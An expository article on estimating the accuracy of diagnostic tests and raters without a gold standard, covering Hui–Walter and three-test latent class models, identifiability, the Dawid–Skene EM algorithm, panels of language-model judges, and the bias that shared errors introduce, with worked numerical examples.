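From A to B, the three shares rise by 24, 18 and 21 percentage points. If accuracy is constant, only a change in prevalence can have caused this, and any further change in prevalence would move the three shares in the same proportions. The researchers can therefore extend the line through A and B in both directions to look for a group in which everyone has the same true status. In such a group, under conditional independence, the share positive on both tests equals the product of the two separate shares. Going up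 from A by 2⅔ times the change from A to B gives 90%, 80% and 72%, which fits because 90% × 80% is 72%. Going down from A by two-thirds of that change gives 10%, 20% and 2%, which also fits. No other point on the line does. The first two shares are the tests' sensitivities at the upper end and their false-positive rates at the lower end. A lies a fifth of the way from the lower end to the upper end, so its prevalence is 20%. Exchanging the ends gives the mirror solution.

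For R tests in S populations there are (2^R − 1) × S free frequencies and 2R + S unknowns. The frequencies are at least as numerous as the unknowns when:

S ≥ R / (2^(R−1) − 1)

Estimating the accuracy of two tests requires data from two populations, but with three tests one population is enough. With a single test, no number of populations is enough, because each new population adds one observed frequency and one unknown prevalence.

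Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer tine test, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated the prevalences at 2.7% and 71.7%. The Mantoux test had a sensitivity of 96.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.7%, and the tine test 96.9% and 1.6%. As a check, they cited results from 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, in whom the sensitivities were 97.0% and 96.7%.

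The agreement is close, but the check came from the same sanatorium study as the second population, and it provides little evidence about the school district, where the model's estimate was only about 15 infected people. Hui and Walter also wrote that independent errors are a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is much less reasonable for two skin tests for the same infection. The model was also hardly needed, because the prevalences were so far apart. When Hui and Walter treated the Mantoux test as perfect, they got a false-positive rate of 1.7% for the tine test from the school district and a sensitivity of 96.6% from the sanatorium. The method is more useful when no population is nearly all ill or nearly all healthy.

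### Why accuracy may differ between populations

Hui and Walter suggested dividing one large population into men and women, or into age groups. This is convenient, but a test may not be equally accurate in each group. Walter and Irwig give the example of mammography, whose error rates may change as breast tissue changes with age. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) reports that, among 1,781 women who had a cervical smear, age and study setting affected the smear's sensitivity or specificity.

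Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why such differences are common. Many diseases are matters of degree, and a test mostly misclassifies people near the dividing line, so it will usually miss more cases in a general practice than in a specialist clinic. Other illnesses also affect accuracy. B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, also rises in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs, so it will give more false positives where those conditions are common. Usher-Smith and colleagues, reviewing earlier evidence, report that about one in three meta-analyses found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence, or 2 to 10 points between populations whose prevalences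 differ by 20 points.

The same problem arises in veterinary medicine, where researchers often use these models. Otero-Abad, Armua-Fernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, note that tests for tapeworm proteins in fox droppings are much more sensitive when a fox carries many worms. Two fox populations with different worm burdens would therefore violate the assumption even if the laboratory tested both in the same way.

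The resulting error can be large. Suppose that population B stays as it was, but the ill people in population A have milder disease, so the two tests' sensitivities there are only 70% and 60%. The false-positive rates remain 10% and 20% in both populations. Hui and Walter's method then gives these results:

| | True value in A | True value in B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, test 1 | 70% | 90% | 94% |
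| Sensitivity, test 2 | 60% | 80% | 84% |
| False-positive rate, test 1 | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| False-positive rate, test 2 | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Prevalence in A | 20% | – | 9% |
| Prevalence in B | – | 50% | 44% |

Both estimated sensitivities are higher than the true value in either population. The researchers couldn't detect this error from the data, because six unknowns can fit six frequencies perfectly.

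Choosing the populations is also difficult. If their prevalences are close, researchers have to extend a line through two nearby points, and small sampling errors move its ends a long way. Populations with very different prevalences avoid this problem, but they are more likely to differ in disease severity and in what other illnesses people have. Dividing people by age or sex is a good choice only if there is reason to think that prevalence differs between the groups but the illness appears the same on the tests.

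### Why counting is not enough

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, given the model's assumptions. Identifying all the unknowns requires at least as many free frequencies as unknowns, but having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee that the unknowns are identifiable. In *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) write that people commonly believe it does, although the statistician Leo Goodman had refuted this in 1974.

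Replacing test 3 with a coin toss gives a simple counterexample. There are still seven equations and seven unknowns, but c13, c23 and t are all zero, so the formula for V becomes zero divided by zero. The coin adds no information, so the researchers effectively have only two tests, and many possible answers fit the results. Hui and Walter's method fails in a similar way if both populations have the same prevalence, because they then give the same point and there is no line to extend.

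Goodman's example has four yes-or-no tests and three classes, which might be healthy, mildly ill and severely ill. It is less obvious because there are more free frequencies (15) than unknowns (14). Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that the frequencies this model can produce vary in only 13 independent directions. Some changes to the 14 unknowns therefore leave every frequency the same, and infinitely many sets of error rates fit equally well.

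A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal gives a condition that does guarantee a unique answer, apart from label swapping. For each test, write one row per class, listing the probability of each result in that class. The Kruskal rank of this table is the largest number I such that any I of its rows are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others). With three conditionally independent tests and r classes, all of them non-empty, the answer is unique if:

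I1 + I2 + I3 ≥ 2r + 2

For two classes, the right-hand side is 6. A yes-or-no test has rank 2 if its sensitivity differs from its false-positive rate, and rank 1 if they are equal, as with the coin. The ranks of three informative tests add up to 6, which just meets the condition. Replacing one of the tests with a coin lowers the sum to 5, so the condition is no longer met.

Allman and colleagues extend the theorem to more tests by grouping them into three bundles and treating each bundle as one test with many possible results. They show that five yes-or-no tests are enough for three or four classes. Their guarantee, which they call generic identifiability, allows exceptions, such as a test exactly as accurate as a coin flip, provided the exceptional values have probability zero. They consider this sufficient for most data analysis.

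In practice, a test's results can be close enough to random to cause problems for this method. Ngwewondo, Mbah and colleagues (2026) applied the two-class, three-test model to data from 143 women in Cameroon in *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis*. Female genital schistosomiasis occurs when eggs of a parasitic worm lodge in the genital tract. The three tests were PCR on a genital swab, a search for eggs in urine, and an examination for visible lesions. The model estimated that PCR had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%.

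But PCR barely agreed with the other tests. It was positive for 22 of the 33 women in whom the first reviewer saw lesions (67%) and for 83 of the other 110 (75%). The second reviewer's readings give 74% and 73%, which is almost no association. Under the model, two better-than-chance tests must have a positive covariance, but the covariance between PCR and the first reviewer is slightly negative. The covariances for the other two pairs are positive, so the formula for d1² gives a negative number and there is no valid solution. Software that searches for the best-fitting values will still return an answer, often with a sensitivity or specificity at exactly 0% or 100%. The study's interval for PCR's sensitivity, 95% to 100%, reflects none of this uncertainty, because its calculation treated the estimated number of infected women as known.

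### Repeating one test

The three results need not come from three different tests. Under the "Rule of Three" in Walter (2021), *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy*, researchers can estimate a test's accuracy without a gold standard if they have at least three observations per person.

Using the same test three times with constant accuracy leaves three unknowns: the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Each person can have 0, 1, 2 or 3 positive results, which gives three free frequencies, enough to solve for the three unknowns. Using the test twice would give only two. If test 1 from the invented example were used three times on the 10,000 patients, 1,466 would test positive three times, 702 twice, 1,998 once and 5,834 never. From these counts, the three-test formulas again give V = 1.5, a prevalence of 20%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

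According to Walter, the rule also holds for combinations of different tests, for tests with more than two possible results, and for some designs in which not everyone takes all three tests. For example, researchers may stop testing a person after the first positive result. The possible sequences are then +, −+, −−+ and −−−, which again leaves three free frequencies. This design works only if researchers repeat the same test. Walter and Irwig point out that each new test adds two unknowns but only one frequency, so the unknowns outnumber the frequencies by more at each step.

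Walter and Irwig describe an application to heart transplant patients, who had up to three biopsies each. A pathologist graded each biopsy on a four-point scale for signs that the body was rejecting the heart. With four grades there are 12 error rates and 3 prevalences to estimate. The researchers assumed that a biopsy could never look worse than the patient's true state, which set 6 of the error rates to zero and left 9 unknowns. They had 19 free frequencies, 10 more than they needed to estimate the unknowns, and could use the extra 10 to check how well the model fitted.

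Repeating a test is cheap, but it makes conditional independence harder to defend. Chance errors, such as a badly taken sample, may well differ each time, but an antibody that causes a false positive on Monday will probably still be in the patient's blood on Tuesday. If 100 of 1,000 people are ill and always test positive, 50 healthy people always do too because of such an antibody, and everyone else always tests negative, then each person's three results agree. The model then estimates a prevalence of 15% and an error rate of zero.

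## How does the Dawid–Skene algorithm score raters when nobody has the answers?

Raters in the Dawid–Skene model can be people or machines. They can sort items into more than two categories, and each may have seen only some of the items. The model comes from medicine, and AI researchers now use it to combine the verdicts of several language models.

### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

Clinicians make mistakes when they fill in medical records, and often nobody knows the patient's "true" answer to a question. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate each clinician's error rates anyway, including for questions with more than two possible answers.

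*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes a dataset in which anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. According to Walter and Irwig, there were five anaesthetists. The first read all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others read them once. Each patient therefore had seven ratings, for a total of 315, and there was no reference standard.

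The model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each rating for each true class. Here is an invented one for an anaesthetist who tends to overstate the risk, with grade 1 for the healthiest patients:

| True class | Rates 1 | Rates 2 | Rates 3 | Rates 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

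Each row adds up to 100%. With two classes, the matrix contains only the rater's sensitivity, specificity and their complements, and the model is the two-class model of the previous section. A full matrix shows which mistakes a rater makes as well as how often. If the four classes are equally common, a patient this anaesthetist grades 1 has a 92% chance of being in class 1, while a patient graded 3 has a 62% chance of being in class 3 and a 29% chance of being in class 2. A rater with a consistent bias can still be informative because the model allows for the bias.

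### The two steps

If the true classes were known, counting would give the confusion matrices. If the matrices and the prevalence of each class were known, Bayes' theorem would give the probability that a patient belongs to each class. None of these is known, so the algorithm starts with a guess at the classes and alternates between the two calculations. This is called the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm.

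The usual first guess is the majority vote. Write q(i, k) for the current probability that item i belongs to class k, which at the start is 1 for the class with the most votes and 0 for the others. The maximization step estimates the prevalence ρ(k) of each class, and the probability θj(k, l) that rater j gives rating l to an item of class k:

ρ(k) = [sum of q(i, k) over all items] / [number of items]

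θj(k, l) = [sum of q(i, k) over the items that rater j rated l] / [sum of q(i, k) over all the items that rater j rated]

This is ordinary counting, except that an item with a 70% chance of being in class 1 counts as 0.7 of an item there. The expectation step then recalculates the probabilities. If y(i, j) is the rating that rater j gave to item i:

q(i, k) = ρ(k) × [product over raters of θj(k, y(i, j))] / [the same expression, summed over all classes]

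The new probabilities go back into the first step, and the two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. The product includes only raters who have seen the item. If a rater has seen it three times, the product includes all three ratings as if they were independent. That assumption is doubtful for the first anaesthetist, as it is for any repeated test.

### The algorithm on the 10,000 patients

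The three tests on 10,000 invented patients in the previous section can serve as three raters. The majority vote classifies 2,172 patients as ill. Test 1 is positive for 1,916 of them and for 684 of the other 7,828, so the first estimates of its sensitivity and false-positive rate are 88% and 8.7%. The last row of the table covers the 256 patients who are negative on test 1 but positive on tests 2 and 3.

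| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.7% | 20.6% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, test 1 | 88.2% | 87.1% | 87.3% | 87.7% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, test 2 | 85.5% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 79.9% | 80% |
| Sensitivity, test 3 | 73.5% | 70.3% | 69.7% | 69.6% | 70% |
| Probability that the 256 are ill | 63% | 55% | 53% | 51% | 44% |

The majority vote counts test 1 as missing the disease in all 256 of these patients, although 144 of them are healthy. As the algorithm lowers the 256 patients' estimated probability of illness, it counts fewer misses against test 1 and gives its negative results more weight, which lowers the probability further. The changes become small long before the algorithm finishes, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of it as "slow but sure".

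We can check the final 44% using odds. At 20% prevalence, the odds of illness are 1 to 4. A negative result on test 1 is nine times as likely in a healthy patient (90%) as in an ill one (10%), so it divides the odds by 9. A positive result on test 2 multiplies them by 4 (80% in ill patients against 20% in healthy ones), and a positive result on test 3 multiplies them by 7 (70% against 10%). The final odds are 28 to 36, a probability of 44%.

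Overruling the majority helps only a little here. The majority vote is wrong about 564 of the 10,000 patients, and the model's best guess is wrong about 532. The gain is much larger when raters differ greatly in accuracy. If an expert is right 95% of the time and two novices are each right 60% of the time, with equally common classes and independent errors, the majority is right 82% of the time. The model learns to follow the expert even when both novices disagree with the expert, so it is right 95% of the time.

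Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) point out in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that majority voting is a special case of the model. It assumes that all raters are equally accurate, that they recognise both classes equally well, and that all items are equally difficult. Strictly, it also requires that neither class is rare. If only 1% of patients are ill and each of three tests is right 80% of the time, a patient with two positive results is still probably healthy.

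Han and colleagues also advise against reducing the model's probabilities to a single best label. In their simulation, classifiers trained on the probabilities came closer to the correct answer than those trained on the most probable label. Single labels also give the wrong prevalence for the 10,000 patients. Counting those the model considers more likely ill than healthy gives 1,916, while adding up all the probabilities gives the correct 2,000.

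### What convergence guarantees

The denominator in the formula for q(i, k) is the probability, under the current estimates, of all the ratings that item i received. Multiplying these probabilities over all the items gives the likelihood, which measures how well the estimates explain the data. No round of the EM algorithm can lower the likelihood, and the algorithm repeats until the likelihood stops rising.

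The algorithm may stop at a wrong solution. If every item starts with the same class probabilities, the first step estimates that each rater behaves the same way in every class, the second step returns the probabilities it was given, and the algorithm stops at once. Starting from a majority vote avoids this, but the vote also affects whether the algorithm reaches the correct solution or the mirror solution, which Han and colleagues call the cooperative and the adversarial solution. If most raters do worse than chance, starting from their votes will usually lead to the mirror solution. The model then rates the raters who were mostly wrong as accurate and the few who were mostly right as worse than chance.

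Han and colleagues exclude the adversarial solution by requiring every rater to be better than chance. They warn against this requirement if some raters really are adversarial, and they consider the case where most raters are adversarial an open problem.

Small samples cause a different problem. A four-by-four confusion matrix has 12 free probabilities, so five anaesthetists and the prevalences of four classes give 63 unknowns to estimate from 45 patients. Some cells of the matrices will be estimated from hardly any patients. Pullin and colleagues note that the EM algorithm often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper, and that such values are usually implausible.

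An estimate of zero is also permanent. If the second anaesthetist gave a 2 to none of the patients whom the majority vote puts in class 4, the first step estimates that this anaesthetist never gives a class 4 patient a 2. The algorithm then gives any patient they graded 2 zero probability of being in class 4, whatever the other four anaesthetists say. Later rounds can't correct the estimate, because they recalculate it from those same patients, who now count as zero towards class 4.

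The usual remedy is a prior distribution, which works roughly like adding imaginary ratings to the real ones. Pullin and colleagues' software adds the equivalent of eight ratings for each rater and true class, 60% of them correct. This keeps the estimates away from 0 and 1. It also favours the cooperative solution, because it assumes that raters are mostly right. But with few items, that assumption may influence the result more than the data do.

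Other ways of fitting the model share these difficulties with the EM algorithm. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of a guide to the statistical programming language Stan, notes that a general-purpose optimiser gives the same answer as the 1979 algorithm if the prior is flat. Even the estimates with the highest possible likelihood are the best only under the model's assumptions.

### Items that are harder than others

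One of those assumptions is that all items of the same class are equally hard to classify. In practice, some cavities are obvious on an X-ray and others are barely visible.

If five raters are each right 80% of the time, every item is equally hard, and they err independently, all five are right on about 33% of items. If instead each rater is right 99% of the time on an easy half of the items and 61% of the time on a hard half, the average is still 80%, but all five are right on about 52% of items. The errors are also no longer independent. When one rater is wrong, the item is probably hard, so the chance that a second rater is also wrong rises from 20% to 38%.

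Han and colleagues add three properties of each item to the model. With α for a rater's ability on items of the relevant class (on a log-odds scale), the probability of a correct rating becomes:

P(correct) = λ + (1 − λ) × logistic(δ × (α − β))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The item's difficulty is β. Without guessing, a rater whose ability equals β is right half the time. The discrimination δ determines how sharply the item separates good raters from poor ones, and λ is the chance of guessing correctly. If β and λ are 0 and δ is 1 for every item, the formula reduces to the plain Dawid–Skene model. The formula comes from educational testing, where researchers use it to describe exam questions.

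They fitted 18 versions of this model to two datasets. In one, five dentists each judged whether roughly 4,000 dental X-rays showed caries. In the other, nearly 200 online workers each judged some of roughly 3,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second. To check a model's fit, they simulated new ratings from it and compared these with the real ones.

On the X-rays, the plain model reproduced how often each dentist said yes, but not how many dentists said yes to each X-ray. It predicted too many split votes and too little agreement, as expected if the X-rays varied in difficulty. Fewer than one in a thousand datasets simulated from the plain model had a statistic as high as the real one. When the model included difficulty, 22% did, which is unremarkable.

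No version of the model passed the check on votes per item for the sentences. The figure was 0.2% for the plain model and 0.6% with difficulty. Adding difficulty still brought the simulated votes visibly closer to the real ones. The workers each rated far fewer items than the dentists, and more of them seem to have answered at random. So difficulty explains much of the misfit on the X-rays but not all of it on the sentences, and raters may also err together for other reasons.

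### An answer key that need not be true

Han and colleagues note that researchers studying culture developed models of this kind independently. In the 1980s, William Batchelder and A. Kimball Romney worked on what they called "test theory without an answer key". An anthropologist might ask members of a community true-or-false questions, for example whether a given illness is contagious, without knowing which answers the community considers correct. The aim is to recover those answers and estimate how well each informant knows them.

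In a simple version, each informant either knows the community's answer or guesses with a coin toss. If two informants know the answers to shares D1 and D2 of the questions, they give the same answer to a share (1 + D1 × D2) / 2, because they match whenever both know the answer and half of the time otherwise. Three informants who match on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions must therefore know 80%, 60% and 40% of the answers. For the first informant:

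D1² = (2 × 0.74 − 1) × (2 × 0.66 − 1) / (2 × 0.62 − 1) = 0.64, so D1 = 0.8

This is the same reasoning that gave the accuracy of three tests from their covariances, but here the answer key represents what the group believes. Eighteenth-century physicians would probably have agreed that bloodletting helps against fever. The method would recover "true" as the answer, rate the physicians who said so as competent, and give a low score to a sceptic who was right. That result is correct for an anthropologist studying what physicians believed, but wrong for someone who wants to know how to treat a fever.

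The Dawid–Skene model has the same limitation, and Han and colleagues accordingly say that their own version infers "consensus categories".

### Panels of language-model judges

Researchers often use language models to grade other models' work, such as summaries, and use several judges because each has its own biases. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reports that most such panels average the scores or take a majority vote. Some newer methods weight the judges. One of these, SkillAggregation (2025), trains a neural network on the probabilities that the judges assign to a yes-or-no verdict.

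Ahn compared several ways of combining grades from five judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models. The judges graded news summaries, replies in a dialogue and translations, all of which people had already rated. Ahn withheld the human ratings from every method and used them only to score the results. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 if the two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. AGORA is Ahn's own method.

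| Items | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,600 summaries | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| 50 summaries | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| All 360 replies | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| 50 replies | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| All 19,725 translations | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| 50 translations | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

The Dawid–Skene model does better than the average on the full sets, though not by much, and most of its advantage disappears with 50 items. The reason is the same as with the anaesthetists. On a five-point scale, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells, and with 50 summaries 86% of the cells have fewer than five observations. When Ahn drew 30 other panels at random, the Dawid–Skene model did worse than the plain average with 50 items on all three kinds of task. (Ahn ran the algorithm for 10 rounds, which may not always have been enough.)

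AGORA places all the items on a single scale of quality and estimates five numbers for each judge, instead of the Dawid–Skene model's 25: one for how closely the judge's scores follow quality, and four for where the judge draws the lines between grades. It also uses the order of the grades, whereas the Dawid–Skene model treats a 4 and a 5 as simply different categories.

Ahn also checked whether the method had scored the judges correctly, which is closer to the question a diagnostic researcher would ask. Across 14 judges, the weights AGORA learned without labels correlated with the judges' measured agreement with people at 0.65 for summaries, 0.82 for replies and 0.66 for translations. These correlations are high enough to pick out weak judges, but not to replace measuring their agreement with people. Choosing a good judge may also matter as much as combining several. Gemma 4 31B, a model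 outside the main panel, reached 0.566 on the summaries by itself, slightly higher than any method that combined the panel's five judges.

Human ratings of a summary are opinions, so these correlations don't show how often a panel is right. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) used five benchmarks with answer labels, which they again withheld until the end. The panels' majority votes were wrong on 19% to 37% of items. On one benchmark, MMLU, which consists of exam questions with known answers, a panel of 17 judges was wrong 23% of the time.

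The researchers then tested whether the Dawid–Skene model's certainty could be used to identify which verdicts to trust. They ranked the MMLU questions by how certain the model was about each and kept the more certain half. The majority vote was still wrong on 9% of those questions. The model's certainty is therefore useful, but the judges sometimes agree on a wrong verdict, and their agreement makes the model more certain. Ba and colleagues' own score also uses each judge's confidence and, where they have the data, whether verdicts change when the two answers swap places. In the half of the questions that this score ranked as more trustworthy, the error rate was 6%.

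## What happens to the estimates when tests share errors?

Latent class models, including the Dawid–Skene model, treat agreement between tests as evidence that the tests are accurate. Tests that make the same mistakes also agree, so the models overestimate their accuracy and can underestimate the accuracy of a test that errs independently.

### Why medical tests share errors

Two tests often detect the same thing. The textbook chapter *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* gives the example of bluish skin and a low oxygen reading as signs of pneumonia. Both show that the blood lacks oxygen, so both miss patients whose pneumonia hasn't lowered their oxygen. In *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang build this into a model in which each test measures a biological phenomenon that reflects the disease.

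Biologically unrelated tests can still share errors on borderline cases, as the dentists did on X-rays that were hard to read. If doctors define coronary heart disease as an artery that is at least 70% blocked, most tests are more likely to miss a patient with a 71% blockage than one with a 98% blockage. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, adds that clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge borderline patients in the same way.

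A different illness can also make several tests wrong at once. Someone with abdominal pain but no appendicitis may have an infection that causes both a fever and a high white cell count, each of which suggests appendicitis. A contaminated swab may also turn every test on it positive. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, suspect that tests for the worm infection schistosomiasis share false positives when a clinic runs several on one urine specimen and the patient has blood in the urine for some other reason. They also suspect that tests given by the same nurse may share errors.

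Prenatal screening for Down syndrome shows how large the effect can be, because an invasive test can establish whether the fetus has the condition. Two ultrasound signs at about 13 weeks are a thick layer of fluid at the back of the neck and an absent nasal bone. In the textbook chapter's data on 5,223 fetuses with normal chromosomes, the nasal bone was absent in 7.5% of those with the thick layer of fluid, but in only 2.0% of the others. The likely reason is that some normal fetuses develop slowly and show both signs. Although the correlation between the two false positives is only about 0.10, finding both signs multiplies the odds of Down syndrome by 69 in the data, compared with 194 if the signs were independent. For a fetus with a 6% chance of Down syndrome beforehand, finding both raises the chance to 81%, rather than 92.5%.

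### The 10,000 patients again

Suppose that tests 1 and 2 from the invented example share errors. The prevalence and each test's accuracy stay the same, and test 3 still errs independently. But among both ill and healthy people, the share who test positive on both tests 1 and 2 is 4.32 percentage points higher than independence predicts. This is a covariance of 0.0432 within each group, or a correlation of 0.36. The share of healthy people whom both tests wrongly call ill rises from 2% to 6.3%.

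| Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Patients | Ill (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 1,119 | 1,068 |
| + | + | − | 913 | 458 |
| + | − | + | 221 | 192 |
| + | − | − | 347 | 82 |
| − | + | + | 161 | 52 |
| − | + | − | 1,007 | 22 |
| − | − | + | 699 | 88 |
| − | − | − | 5,533 | 38 |

In the three-test formulas, the only input that changes is c12, the covariance between tests 1 and 2 over all patients. It rises from 0.0768 to 0.12. (The three-way term t stays the same because the extra covariance is equal in the two classes, so its effects cancel.) The larger c12 lowers V from 1.5 to 1.2, which raises the estimated prevalence from 20% to 24% and makes ρ(1 − ρ) 0.184. For tests 1 and 3, the formulas then give:

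d1² = c12 × c13 / (c23 × ρ(1 − ρ)) = 0.12 × 0.0768 / (0.0576 × 0.184) = 0.87

d3² = c13 × c23 / (c12 × ρ(1 − ρ)) = 0.0768 × 0.0576 / (0.12 × 0.184) = 0.20

The inflated c12 is in the numerator of the estimates for tests 1 and 2, but in the denominator for test 3. The estimate of d1, the gap between test 1's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.93, while the estimate of d3 falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Test 3 agrees with the other two tests much less than they agree with each other, which under the model can only mean that test 3 is poor.

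The "both classes" column below gives the full results. The last two columns are for tests that share errors only among healthy people (false positives) or only among ill people (misses).

| | True value | Both classes | Healthy only | Ill only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| Sensitivity, test 1 | 90% | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| Sensitivity, test 2 | 80% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
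| Sensitivity, test 3 | 70% | 56% | 55% | 70% |
| False-positive rate, test 1 | 10% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| False-positive rate, test 2 | 20% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| False-positive rate, test 3 | 10% | 11% | 10% | 11% |

All these wrong estimates fit their data perfectly, because three tests leave no spare frequencies for checking the model. When the tests share errors in both classes, for instance, the model's estimates imply that the 1,119 patients with three positive results include 1,115 ill people and 4 healthy ones. The true split is 1,068 and 51, but the researchers see only the total.

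The estimates for individual patients can be much further off than the accuracy figures suggest. In the "both classes" case, 913 patients are positive on tests 1 and 2 but negative on test 3. The model gives each of them a 96% chance of being ill, but only half are. Test 3 was correct for the 455 who are healthy, yet the model treats most of those results as false negatives.

### Rare diseases

In the "healthy only" column, more healthy people test positive on both tests 1 and 2 than independent errors would produce, so the model assigns 661 of them to the ill class. Their results on tests 1 and 2 follow the same pattern as ill people's, so the estimated sensitivities of those tests stay correct. Test 3 flags only 10% of them, so its estimated sensitivity drops. In the "ill only" column, the model instead assigns 165 ill people to the healthy class.

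If a disease is rare, even a small share of the healthy people can outnumber the ill people in the class that the model labels ill. Torrance calculated the effect for three tests that each had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 25%. Two of them shared errors to the greatest extent that her model allowed. When the true prevalence was 40%, the model estimated it at 42%, and estimated sensitivity at 98% for the two dependent tests and 80% for the independent one. When the true prevalence was 5%, the model estimated it at 18%, and estimated sensitivity at 100% for the dependent tests and 53% for the independent one. Torrance considers these models most dangerous when a disease is rare and false positives are frequent, and notes that this combination is common in screening.

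### Three hearing tests

Pepe and Janes tried the three-test model on data from 666 subjects who had taken three tests for hearing impairment and whose true hearing status was known. They fitted the model to the test results alone, then compared its estimates with the truth.

| | Sensitivity (estimated) | Sensitivity (true) | False-positive rate (estimated) | False-positive rate (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
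| Test 1 | 84% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| Test 2 | 76% | 63% | 13% | 36% |
| Test 3 | 90% | 75% | 31% | 54% |

The model also estimated that 54% of the subjects had impaired hearing, when only 42% did. The estimates make tests 1 and 2 look fairly good, but all three tests are weak. Test 3, for example, flags 75% of people with impaired hearing but also 54% of people without it.

Pepe and Janes knew the true status, so they could test the independence assumption directly. Their test statistic was 169.4, whereas independent errors would have given a value around 6. Their counts give a correlation of between 0.31 and 0.47 for any two tests within a class. Hearing status accounts for only about 15% of the covariance between tests 1 and 2, and shared errors account for the rest, but the model attributes all of the covariance to hearing status. No test was independent of the others, so none was underrated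 as test 3 was in the invented example.

The errors are just as plain when the subjects are grouped by their results:

| Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Subjects | Impaired (model) | Impaired (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | 162 | 1% | 23% |
| − | − | + | 85 | 14% | 32% |
| − | + | − | 29 | 15% | 21% |
| + | − | − | 31 | 24% | 35% |
| − | + | + | 50 | 78% | 44% |
| + | − | + | 75 | 86% | 37% |
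| + | + | − | 27 | 87% | 52% |
| + | + | + | 207 | 99% | 63% |

Given the model's probabilities, the obvious rule is to diagnose impaired hearing in anyone with at least two positive tests. If the model were right, this rule would wrongly flag about 9% of people with normal hearing and miss about 7% of those with impaired hearing. Pepe and Janes found that it wrongly flags 42% and misses 30%.

### When the model overstates accuracy

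In the hearing study the model flattered every test, while in the invented example it flattered two and was unfair to the third. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives conditions under which the estimates can only be too favourable. He distinguishes a person's true status from their latent class, which is the group that the model constructs to explain the test results. Building on a result that Uebersax published in 1988, he shows that a model without other information about each case understates both of a test's error rates, or at best gets them right, if:

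- the test's estimated false-positive rate and estimated miss rate add up to no more than 100%, so that it does no worse than chance at detecting the latent class; and
- among people in the same latent class, their true status says nothing more about the test's result.

The "healthy only" example shows how this works. The latent ill class there contains the 2,000 ill people and 661 healthy ones, and test 1 is positive for 90% of both groups, so the second condition holds. The other 7,339 healthy people are in the latent healthy class, where test 1 is positive for 2.8%. Its true false-positive rate is the average over all the healthy people:

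(7,339 × 2.8% + 661 × 90%) / 8,000 = 10%

The model's estimate is 2.8% because it leaves out the 661 misplaced people. Putting them back can only raise the rate, because any test that beats chance is positive more often in the latent ill class than in the latent healthy class. The same argument applies to misses.

Test 3 breaks the second condition. Within the latent ill class, it is positive for 70% of the ill people but only 10% of the healthy ones, so its result still depends heavily on true status. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply, and the model understates test 3's sensitivity. Researchers can check the first condition from the fitted model, but to check the second they would need to know people's true status.

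Spencer also cites a survey in which Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about their grades in three ways and then checked the university's records. People who had failed a course or barely passed one often concealed it, and many concealed it every time. For two of the questions, the model estimated that 1% or 2% of the people with a low grade had denied it, but about a quarter had. For the third, it estimated 45%, but the true figure was 59%. The estimated false-positive rates were nearly right, since few people claim a bad grade they never received. This is the pattern in the "ill only" column, including a prevalence that is too low. The published rates imply that about 60% of the graduates had a low grade, while the model's estimates imply 45%.

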